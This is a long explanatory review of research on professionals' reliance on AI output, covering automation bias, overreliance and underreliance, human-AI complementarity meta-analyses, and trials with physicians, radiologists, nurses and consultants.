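# When professionals can safely rely on AI output

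## What does it mean to rely on AI output safely?

Doctors, lawyers, programmers and consultants increasingly use AI systems to produce diagnoses, legal drafts, code and analyses. They decide what to do with the output and are responsible for the result. In research on this subject, relying on AI output means letting it wholly or partly determine one's decision or work product.

*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (2021), a paper on who should pay for medical errors, describes an ordinary case. A junior doctor in a busy emergency department sees a patient with chest pain. She takes the history, examines the patient, collects a heart tracing and blood tests, then consults the department's new AI system for chest pain, as the guideline requires. Suppose the system's output is that the pain comes from a strained muscle and the patient can go home. The output may be right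 or wrong, and the doctor may accept or reject it, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Doctor accepts the output | Doctor rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

*Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, 2024), a Microsoft synthesis of about 50 papers, uses much the same grid. Appropriate reliance means accepting AI output when it is right and rejecting or correcting it when it is wrong. If the AI correctly diagnoses a strained muscle and the doctor keeps the patient overnight anyway, she has underrelied and taken up a bed unnecessarily. If he is having a heart attack and she accepts the same diagnosis and sends him home, she has overrelied. Rejecting the wrong diagnosis is only part of her task, because she still has to find the right one herself.

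The grid treats every output as wholly right or wholly wrong, but a ten-page contract or a working program is usually partly right and partly wrong. Passi and colleagues point out that much generated text also has no reference answer to check it against. Professionals accept or reject such output one clause or line at a time, and they can overrely on one paragraph while needlessly rewriting the next.

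Researchers also disagree about how to judge a decision to accept AI advice. Passi and colleagues discuss an example from Fok and Weld in which a person who is right 60% of the time on a task accepts advice from an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, and the advice turns out to be wrong. This is overreliance if judged by the outcome, but it was the correct choice given what the person could expect beforehand. Most experiments judge by outcome because the experimenters know the answers. Working professionals do not know the answers and have to choose by expected accuracy. A single accepted error is therefore weak evidence of carelessness, and a pattern of them across many cases is much stronger evidence.

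### Automation bias and negative consultation

Much of this vocabulary comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, and predates current AI by decades. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation (relying on it when one should not) from disuse (rejecting its capabilities). *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both. Pilots who trusted their autopilot failed to take over even as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and undermined their potential benefits.

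Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Mosier and colleagues, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet* (2024), a paper on hiring algorithms, call it the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person follows a wrong recommendation, as when the doctor reads "strained muscle" and discharges the patient. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the doctor prescribes two drugs that interact dangerously and does not look further because no alert appears. Errors of omission are easy to overlook because there is no advice to accept or reject. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) notes that the bias is reportedly strongest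 when a machine classifies a case as normal, which is also when a busy clinician has least reason to keep looking. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent, confident text from a language model makes the bias worse, but found no study that tests this directly.

A stricter measure of harm counts negative consultations, cases in which wrong AI advice overturns a person's correct judgment. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) proposed this measure in *Automation bias*, a systematic review centred on healthcare. In the medical studies they gathered, the rate was 6% to 11%. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) found a rate of about 7% among 28 trained pathology experts. The experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI predictions.

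The measured rate of overreliance can depend heavily on how overreliance is defined. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to classify 24 sets of skin-lesion images as benign or malignant, showed them AI advice, and let them revise their answers. The researchers had set the advice to be wrong in 5 of the 24 cases, which gave 1,115 judgments with wrong advice. In 543 of these, the dermatologist had already been wrong and stayed wrong. In 82, the dermatologist had been right and changed to a wrong answer. Counting both groups as overreliance gives a rate of 56%. Counting only the 82 changed answers, out of the 569 that were right to begin with, gives 14%. Only the second rate isolates the effect of the advice, because the first includes errors the dermatologists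 had made before seeing it.

Both definitions are in wide use. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found ten that looked only at whether the final decision followed right or wrong advice, and ten that looked at how people resolved a disagreement with the AI. Overreliance rates from different studies are therefore not comparable unless the reader checks which cases each rate's denominator includes. The stricter definition, based on disagreements, also requires a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice. Most of the 22 experiments got this record by having participants answer first. In everyday practice, professionals often see the AI output first, and then nobody, including the professional, can tell afterwards whether it overturned a correct judgment. This literature is also limited because 20 of the 22 experiments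 used lay people or crowd workers, many of them on tasks outside their expertise.

The dermatologists' larger failing was relying on the advice too little. In 1,384 judgments they started out wrong and received correct advice, but they switched to the right answer in only 139 of them, or 10%. Their accuracy rose by about one percentage point, to 65%, although the advice was right 79% of the time. Part of that gap exists because the researchers marked any answer near the middle of the benign-to-malignant scale as incorrect.

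### Trust and reliance

Asking professionals how far they trust AI is not enough to show how far they rely on it, because trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that someone or something, such as a machine, will help them achieve their aims when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. They argue that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. For example, an operator may intend to use a system they trust but have no time to switch it on. Operators may also have to use systems they distrust.

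*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) measured both how much clinicians trusted AI recommendations and whether they accepted them. Each of 68 clinicians, 59 of them nurses, reviewed 21 short fictional cases with an AI recommendation that was deliberately wrong in 11. On a seven-point scale, they trusted the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than the right ones, before anyone told them which were which. They still accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748), and they rejected 16% of the right ones (112 of 680, counting some timed-out answers as rejections). The AI was wrong in about half the cases, far more often than any AI a hospital would buy, so these figures are poor estimates of error rates in practice. But they do show that clinicians can doubt an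 output and still accept it.

Self-reported trust explained about 6% of the variation in how far the dermatologists moved towards the AI's advice. A survey in which staff report healthy scepticism is therefore weak evidence that they catch errors. Measuring that requires comparing the AI output they accepted with the correct answers.

### How acceptance rates turn into accuracy

An invented example shows how the four outcomes relate to overall accuracy. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of cases and a professional working alone is right in 70%. The professional accepts 95% of the AI's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. After rejecting an answer, the professional redoes the work, sometimes reaching the same answer again, and is right 70% of the time.

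Out of 1,000 cases, the AI is right in 900. The professional accepts 855 of those and rejects 45, but still gets about 31 of the rejected cases right. The AI is wrong in the other 100. The professional accepts 50 of those and rejects 50, and gets 35 of the rejected cases right. The total is about 921 correct cases, or 92%, compared with 90% for the AI alone and 70% for the professional alone.

If the professional instead accepts 80% of the wrong answers and nothing else changes, only 20 wrong answers get a second look. The professional corrects 14 of them, and the total number of correct answers drops to about 900. The joint accuracy is then 90%, no better than the AI alone.

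In general, write *p* for the AI's accuracy, *h* for the professional's accuracy after a rejection, *a* for the share of right answers accepted and *w* for the share of wrong answers accepted. Then

joint accuracy = *pa* + *p*(1 − *a*)*h* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *w*)*h*

and the pair beats the AI alone only if

(1 − *p*)(1 − *w*)*h* > *p*(1 − *a*)(1 − *h*).

The left side is the share of all cases in which the professional repairs an AI error, and the right side is the share in which the professional spoils a correct answer. In the first version of the example, these shares are 3.5% and 1.35%. They would be equal at a catch rate (the share of wrong outputs that the professional detects) of about 19%.

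The inequality also implies that a reviewer who improves the results of a mediocre system can worsen those of a good one while reviewing in exactly the same way. Suppose the same professional, with the original 50% catch rate, reviews an AI that is right 98% of the time. There are now few errors to correct, and rejecting one right answer in twenty lowers accuracy slightly more than before. Joint accuracy is 97.2%, below the AI's own 98%.

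The example assumes that the professional is equally accurate on every case, which is a strong simplification. Cases that an AI gets wrong may be hard for people too. If the professional in the first version gets only 40% of those cases right, joint accuracy falls from 92% to just under 91%. If the AI's errors are immediately obvious to an expert, and the professional gets 95% of those cases right after rejecting the output, joint accuracy rises to about 93%. The example also leaves out the time spent checking.

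### Why average accuracy is not enough

A joint accuracy of 92% still leaves 80 wrong results in every 1,000, and the figure doesn't measure how serious they are. In an emergency department, the errors might all involve patients kept overnight for unnecessary observation, or they might include several patients sent home with heart attacks. A reviewer can score well on average and still be dangerous if they catch most small errors but miss the serious ones.

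*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) shows that decision support can reduce errors on average and still lead to serious ones when it fails. Correct computer alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% among the participants, who were medical students, so an average over mostly correct alerts would make the system look like a clear success. But when alerts failed to appear where they should have, the students missed 28.7% more errors than they did with no decision support. Most of the missed errors were serious, and some were potentially lethal. Errors can also become larger without becoming more frequent, as they did when Rosbach and colleagues put pathologists under time pressure.

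Whether somebody can undo the error matters as much. A lawyer who finds an invented precedent in a draft can delete it, but once the brief is filed, the lawyer has to correct it with the court and may be sanctioned. Withdrawing a faulty software release does not recover any customer data it has exposed. If a later step reliably catches mistakes, it may be acceptable for an earlier check to miss a share of them that would be reckless in surgery.

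Küper and colleagues state the usual position in medicine, that the physician must make the final decision for ethical and legal reasons. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* questions whether, in practice, the system advises and the doctor decides. The paper notes that automation bias is common in medical decisions, and that various measures reduce it but none reliably removes it. If so, making the junior doctor liable for the discharge does not by itself help her see that the output was wrong, and the patient's risk stays roughly the same.

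Whether a professional can safely rely on an AI output therefore depends on facts about people at work, and three questions need evidence. Can the person tell wrong answers from right ones often enough to fix more errors than they introduce? Does giving the AI a narrower task make errors rarer or easier to see? How do haste and tiredness affect a reviewer who would catch the mistake when rested and unhurried?

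## Is a professional with AI more accurate than either alone?

On average, people working with AI do better than people working alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is stronger on the task. When the combination beats both, researchers call it complementarity, or synergy. Experiments have produced this less often than people might expect.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) made the first large attempt to measure whether people with AI do better than either alone. They pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported scores for the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. They put the different measures on one scale using Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples.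 By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever did better alone, the human or the AI.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The pair beat both by 0.46 when people were stronger, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was stronger. Both outcomes occurred in one of the pooled experiments, which gave crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) an AI that was right 73% of the time in each task. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have been more accurate if they had always followed it. When identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are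 also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

Tasks that involve choosing among fixed options, such as diagnosis, showed a loss of 0.27, while tasks that involve creating something open-ended, such as a text or an image, showed a gain of 0.19. The gain is based on only 34 comparisons and could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

### The self-updating meta-analysis

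Most of those experiments used older AI that predicts or classifies. In October 2026, the same three researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a meta-analysis that AI agents carry out, from search to statistics, and rerun as new studies appear.

To qualify, a study must be an original, peer-reviewed experiment in English in which people worked with generative AI. It must also report how people performed with and without the AI in enough detail to calculate an effect. The search began in June 2026 with 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. Whenever a paper passes, an agent collects the papers it cites and the papers that cite it, and those go through the same screening. By 26 October this had produced 15,495 records. The agents chose 2,403 for full reading and kept 420. The researchers acknowledge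 that their checks on this process were small. They checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had a model from another company recheck 30 more. The model's decisions matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and it found no wrong figures among the extracted results.

The 420 papers yielded 1,955 effects, and people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the effects, from 54 experiments, included a score for the AI alone. In those, people with AI fell short of the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduces the shortfall to 0.20. Generative AI has therefore not changed the pattern, and because the 2024 and 2026 intervals overlap, there is no good reason to think the shortfall has grown. The pattern in healthcare is similar. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial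 Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies by Liu and colleagues, in which AI generally helped clinicians, but clinicians with AI outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

The benchmark in these comparisons is whichever of the two, professional or AI, did better alone in that experiment. This is a harsh standard, because in a small experiment part of that lead is luck, and a manager has to choose between them before knowing which will do better. Peer review also delays publication, so the studies lean towards models that developers have since replaced.

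People gained most over working alone when the AI was better at the task than they were. Gains were also larger when the AI explained its output and smaller among crowdworkers, so experiments with crowdworkers may understate what professionals gain. The paper reports one predictor of person and AI together beating either alone, which is dividing the work so that they handle different subtasks (*p* = 0.031). The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments of that kind and no clear effect. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways. The finding is therefore weak evidence that dividing the work causes the gain, but a good reason to test it in controlled experiments.

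### The conditions for beating both

A hospital cannot tell from an average over hundreds of tasks whether its own clinicians will improve on its AI. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) works out the conditions necessary for them to do so.

Suppose a clinician answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows a lesion, the AI answers it too, and the clinician then gives a final answer. Each case can be recorded as three digits, one for each answer in that order, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. For example, 011 means the clinician was wrong at first, the AI was right, and the final answer was right. There are eight such patterns, and Pr(011) is the share of all cases with the pattern 011.

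The final answers are more accurate than the AI alone if

Pr(101) + Pr(001) > Pr(010) + Pr(110)

and more accurate than the clinician alone if

Pr(011) + Pr(001) > Pr(100) + Pr(110).

Complementarity requires both. The first line restates the earlier inequality between repaired AI errors and spoiled correct answers, using quantities that a hospital can count if it records clinicians' first answers.

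The conditions become simpler if clinicians never depart from an answer on which they and the AI agree. The patterns 001 and 110 then disappear, which leaves

Pr(101) > Pr(010) and Pr(011) > Pr(100).

Campagner and colleagues call the first condition human correction, which means that when clinicians overrule the AI, they are right more often than wrong. The second is algorithmic correction, which means that when clinicians give way to the AI, it is right more often than wrong. If the AI is more accurate than the clinicians, the second condition follows from the first, so it is enough to check the first.

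The researchers then counted the patterns in seven sets of clinical data. Two of them had very different results. In one, 21 endoscopists used a real AI tool to diagnose bowel lesions from video clips. In the other, radiologists used a simulated AI tool to classify knee scans.

| Pattern | What happened | Bowel lesions | Knee scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 954 | 202 |
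| 010 | Kept a wrong answer against right advice | 251 | 238 |
| 011 | Switched to a right answer on right advice | 827 | 46 |
| 100 | Gave up a right answer for wrong advice | 540 | 21 |
| 001 | Both wrong, final answer right | 245 | 1 |
| 110 | Both right, final answer wrong | 173 | 11 |
| | **Accuracy: clinician, AI, together** | 77%, 73%, 80% | 76%, 80%, 77% |

The endoscopists meet both conditions comfortably. The radiologists fail human correction, 202 to 238, and end up below the AI.

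Clinicians with AI were more accurate than either alone in three of the seven datasets. In those three, the clinicians alone were slightly more accurate than the AI, while in the other four the AI was more accurate. The 2024 meta-analysis found the same split. Counts from Campagner and colleagues suggest that the main problem in the four failed datasets was underreliance on the AI. The radiologists kept a wrong answer against right advice 238 times and gave up a right answer for wrong advice 21 times. Even if the clinicians in the failed datasets had never yielded to wrong advice, three of the four groups would still have scored below the AI. Campagner and colleagues instead attribute the failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it.

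The conditions are arithmetic and can't be used to predict which clinicians will meet them. Researchers simulated the AI in five of the seven datasets, so the exact counts depend partly on the errors they chose to build in.

### Consultants using GPT-4

In the best-known experiment with professionals outside medicine, the problem was overreliance on AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. They released the results in September 2023, and *Organization Science* published the final version in March 2026. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) summarises that version.

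One assignment, which GPT-4 could do well, was to develop a new product and plan its launch. Consultants using GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster, and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. Those who had scored in the lower half on an earlier test improved by 31%, and those in the upper half by 11%.

The other assignment was a brand strategy case. The spreadsheets pointed to one answer, and remarks buried in the interview notes pointed to another. GPT-4 handled the numbers but missed the remarks. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants got the case right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 plus the introduction. Averaged over the two AI groups, consultants with AI were about 19 percentage points less likely to be right. The BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's think tank, reports the same drop as 23% because it divides the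 19 points by the original 84.5.

These figures compare consultants with and without GPT-4, so they cannot show whether the consultants improved on what GPT-4 would have written alone. The think tank's account suggests that they did not on the product task, where people did best when they left GPT-4's output unchanged. On the brand case, participants went wrong by accepting its output, even when the researchers had warned them about wrong answers.

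GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one might well find the remarks in the interview notes. The experiment is still useful because both assignments resembled the consultants' daily work, and nothing in the output showed which one GPT-4 had got wrong.

### Physicians using language models

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been released publicly, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training data. All the physicians could use their usual reference works, and half could also use GPT-4. For each case, physicians in both groups gave three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the most likely diagnosis, and the next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group they came from.

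The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points, with an interval from −4 to 8. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that this interval excludes a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The 92% is a score for the whole written answer, though it has been widely cited, often as if it meant that 92% of diagnoses were correct. It comes from three runs through six cases. The researchers had also refined the prompt for those runs, while the physicians wrote their own, and 14 of the 50 physicians had used the chatbot once or never. Physicians may have prompted the chatbot badly, stuck to their first idea, or dismissed suggestions that contradicted that idea, but the trial tested none of these explanations.

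Later trials have mostly found larger gains. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher and took about two minutes longer per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), clinicians working with a version of GPT-4 customised for joint diagnosis scored nearly as high as the AI alone. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* reports that accuracy rose from 59% to 83% among 15 senior orthopaedic physicians, and from 42% to 69% among 27 less senior ones, after they saw suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They diagnosed the same 40 cases both times, so some of the gain may come from the second look. In *The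 effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology experiment, however, standard AI advice added 5 points, and the interval around that estimate includes zero.

A kidney-medicine trial shows most clearly that doctors with AI can be less accurate than the AI alone because they often keep their own wrong answers when it is right. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) recruited 97 doctors, three quarters of them kidney specialists, and counted an answer as correct if the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three. Doctors without AI were correct 37% of the time, doctors who saw GPT-5's suggestions 57.5%, and GPT-5 alone 77%. Doctors in the AI group answered once before seeing the suggestions. In 178 cases their first answer was wrong and GPT-5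 was right, and they corrected 85 of these (48%). Of the 69 first answers that were right, only 1 became wrong after a wrong suggestion. The 69 appear to include cases in which GPT-5 was also right, so doctors may have abandoned right answers at a higher rate when its suggestion was wrong.

Unlike the comparison group in the Goh trial, the doctors without AI had no reference works, which probably makes the gain look larger. The loss relative to GPT-5 is harder to attribute to the study's design. It arose almost entirely because doctors did not take correct advice, as with the radiologists reading knee scans and the dermatologists in the study by Küper and colleagues. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes the same problem among 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI beat 78% of them on a standard accuracy measure, yet they did not improve on average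 when given its output, because they gave it too little weight.

### How accurate does the AI have to be?

If people use advice this unevenly, a hospital might look for a level of AI accuracy at which the unevenness stops mattering. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) tries to calculate that level for nurses, using a computer simulation in which no nurses took part.

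The model first predicts how often a nurse follows the AI. Reliance rises with the AI's accuracy and the difficulty of the task, and falls with the nurse's experience. The predicted error rate is then

error = *R*(1 − *A*)

where *R* is the share of recommendations that the nurse follows and *A* is the AI's accuracy. To keep errors below 10%, the AI needs at least this accuracy:

| Nurse's experience | Simple task | Moderate task | Complex task |
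|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 87.4% | 89.4% |
| 2 years | 83.9% | 87.0% | 89.1% |
| 10 years | 80.6% | 85.1% | 87.9% |

The data can't support the precision of the decimals. The link between accuracy and reliance comes from 3,502 crowdworkers who used an AI to predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet again. The effects of experience and difficulty are assumptions.

The figure for beginners on complex tasks is also less informative than it seems. A nurse who followed every recommendation from an AI that is 90% accurate would be right in 90% of cases. The simulated beginner follows about 94% of the recommendations, so the beginner's accuracy has to be just below 90%.

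The formula assumes, too, that nurses are always right when they ignore the AI. Tajima relaxes this in a second version:

error = *R*(1 − *A*) + (1 − *R*)(1 − *c*)

where *c* is the nurse's own accuracy. On simple tasks, experienced nurses in the model ignore about 43% of the advice even from a perfect AI. If they are right only 70% of the time by themselves, no AI can bring their errors below 10%. Experience lowers the required accuracy in the first version and can put the target out of reach in the second, so the simulation gives no firm answer on whether experienced nurses can work safely with a weaker AI.

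Both versions of the model assume that nurses follow right and wrong advice equally often. Joint accuracy in the second version is therefore a weighted average of the nurse's and the AI's, so it can't be higher than both. In a third version, nurses catch some wrong advice. If they follow half as much of it as before, the AI accuracy that beginners need on complex tasks to keep errors below 20% falls from 78% to 52%. Ten years of experience lowers this only from 78% to 74%. In the model, telling good advice from bad matters far more than seniority. This is plausible for real nurses but still needs testing on them.

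### If the AI is better alone, why keep the reviewer?

The argument for removing the reviewer starts with the kidney trial, where GPT-5 alone was right in about 20 more cases per hundred than the doctors who saw its suggestions. Taken at face value, this means the doctors' involvement led to wrong diagnoses for those patients. Review also takes professionals' time and adds less as AI improves, so people who want to keep the reviewer need to explain what the reviewer adds.

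Part of the answer is that the AI in these trials was not really working alone, because clinicians had questioned and examined the patients and selected the facts for the written case. For this reason, Goh and colleagues warn against reading their result as support for diagnosis without physician oversight, and Bentegeac and colleagues make the same point about cases written around a single diagnosis. This objection limits what the trials show about replacing a doctor, but it is weaker when the AI receives the same raw material as the professional, such as a scan or a contract.

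A second reply is that some errors are worse than others. Suppose an AI assesses 1,000 patients with chest pain and is right about 950. Of its 50 errors, 45 are needless admissions and 5 are missed heart attacks. A reviewer catches 4 of the 5 heart attacks, fixes nothing else, and needlessly admits 30 patients whom the AI had correctly sent home. Accuracy falls from 95% to 92.4%. The reviewer is still worth having if missing a heart attack is more than 7.5 times (30 ÷ 4) as bad as an unnecessary night in hospital, and few doctors would doubt that it is.

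Test results seldom show how common such errors are. An AI that makes no severe errors in 300 test cases could still have a severe error rate as high as 1 in 100, at 95% confidence, and the physician trials used far fewer than 300 distinct cases.

The reply works only if reviewers catch the severe errors. The risk that the AI will miss a heart attack, for example, justifies having a reviewer only if the reviewer would catch it.

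Unfamiliar cases raise a similar difficulty, because an AI may do much worse than its average on a kind of case that nobody tested. On the brand case, most consultants using GPT-4 reached the right answer even though its output steered them towards the wrong one, so relying on GPT-4 alone would have been worse. But consultants who never saw its output did better still. When the work may be beyond what the AI can do, this favours having someone solve at least some cases independently over having everyone read the AI's answer first.

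At the transplant symposium, Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the study of 227 radiologists, proposed an arrangement between full review and none. AI would read the cases on which it is confident, and clinicians would handle the rest, seeing the AI's advice only when they are unsure themselves. This would stop clinicians from overriding correct answers in the confident cases, but nobody would catch the AI's errors there. Before adopting the scheme, a hospital would need to know how many of those errors are severe.

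## Do expertise and training help professionals catch AI errors?

Experienced professionals often catch more AI errors than beginners do, but they still miss many, and they also tend to reject correct advice more often. It is less clear whether training in using AI helps, because researchers have rarely compared trained professionals with untrained ones.

### A trial with AI-trained physicians

In a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues gave wrong AI advice to physicians who had learned to look out for it (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, *NEJM AI*, 2026). All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the output critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions. They could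 use their normal reference works and, if they wished, read ChatGPT-4o's recommendation for each patient.

Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received ChatGPT's recommendations unmodified. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes scoring much like that in the Goh trial. Three graders marked the answers without knowing which group each answer came from.

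Physicians who received unmodified recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points (interval about 8 to 20). Physicians with unmodified recommendations got the most likely diagnosis right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with flawed ones.

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the flawed recommendations lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared. The effect on participants who read them may have been larger, because only about 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, and the rest could not have been misled by it.

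All the physicians in the trial had 20 hours of training, and wrong advice still lowered their scores by 14 points. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because untrained physicians might have lost as much or far more. In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, AI-trained physicians scored 7.6 points higher when they also saw ratings of the advice's accuracy, so training had left room for improvement.

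In the experiment with BCG consultants, those who received an introduction to AI did worse on the brand case than those who did not. But the introduction was short and taught them to write prompts, so the result is weak evidence about longer training in checking AI output.

Feedback is another way to teach people when to doubt an AI. Choudhury and colleagues studied nurses and physicians who found out after every case whether the AI's recommendation had been right, and who gained or lost ten points accordingly. More than half of the recommendations were wrong, yet over 21 cases the clinicians' trust in them fell by only about half a point on a seven-point scale. In one of the two sets of cases, trust did not clearly fall. Lower trust alone would not have been enough, because the clinicians also needed to learn which recommendations to reject.

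### Automation bias or wrong information?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the Qazi trial shows the effect of wrong information in general, not automation bias, which is deference to machines in particular. A physician who reads a confident but false account of a case will probably do worse whether it comes from a chatbot, a colleague or a textbook. Both groups in the trial got advice from ChatGPT, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the source from the effect of the content.

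A control group could settle whether the 14-point loss was specific to AI advice. Its physicians would receive the same flawed recommendations, word for word, but labeled as coming from an experienced colleague. If they also lost 14 points, the use of AI would not explain the loss. If they lost only 5, the other 9 points would reflect a particular readiness to follow AI.

A group with no advice would also be useful, because good advice can raise scores. Part of the 14-point gap may be help that the group given bad advice did not get, rather than harm. For example, if physicians would score 73% alone, 85% with good advice and 73% with bad advice, the gap between the two groups would be 12 points, even though bad advice left physicians no worse off than working without AI.

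In a similar comparison in 2021, Gaube and colleagues labelled some advice as coming from an AI, although people had written all of it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that wrong advice in that experiment significantly reduced accuracy whichever label it carried. This supports the objection, although attitudes to AI may have changed since then.

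It is reasonable to object that the physicians may have believed a colleague too, but that would leave a patient with the wrong diagnosis no better off. The cause of the error matters more for choosing a remedy. If people trust machines more than they should, a course on the weaknesses of AI might help. If they are poor at spotting false information from any source, they need practice in checking claims against the patient's record. The same gullibility could also do more damage with AI, because an AI can comment on every case, while a colleague usually comments on a few.

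### How planted errors distort the results

In the Qazi trial, half of the recommendations in the flawed group contained errors, far more than a hospital would accept from a real tool. Researchers plant errors because natural ones are too rare to study in a small experiment. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised trial of a lung pathology system, the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. Pathologists erred by adopting its wrong answer in 12 readings, or 0.2% of the total but 10% of those in which the AI was wrong.

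Studies that plant errors in a large share of cases exaggerate the overall harm from AI mistakes. If flawed advice lowers physicians' scores by 28 points on each case where it appears, an AI that is wrong in 2.3% of cases would lower their average score by about 0.6 points, compared with 14 points for an AI that is wrong in half of cases.

Experiments with many planted errors probably overstate how many errors professionals catch in ordinary work. A physician who has just seen two bad recommendations is likely to examine the next more carefully than a physician who has just seen fifty good ones. Participants also know they are being tested. However, researchers may plant errors that are subtler than most of those a real system makes, which would lead the experiments to understate the catch rate.

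Errors that researchers did not plant can also mislead many physicians. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology answer exam-style questions, first alone and then with an AI that searched medical literature. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI appears to have been wrong on roughly one question in eight. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. In 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and the AI was wrong. The physicians kept the right answer in 31 of these cases (65%) and abandoned it in the other 17.

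### Experience in reading mammograms

The best-known evidence that experience helps comes from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. In the experiment, 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to categories in BI-RADS, the standard system for describing breast images. They first read ten mammograms with correct suggestions, supposedly from an AI, which gave them reason to trust it. They then read 40 more, 12 of which came with a wrong suggestion.

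Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category almost 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and less than 20% of the time when it was wrong. Experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, chose correctly 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. Experience more than doubled accuracy when the suggestion was wrong but made almost no difference when it was right.

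Even so, the experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right on the 12 mammograms where the AI's suggestion was incorrect. The experiment compared correct with incorrect AI advice but did not compare readings with and without AI, so the radiologists might have made some of those errors anyway. A wrong BI-RADS category also doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer.

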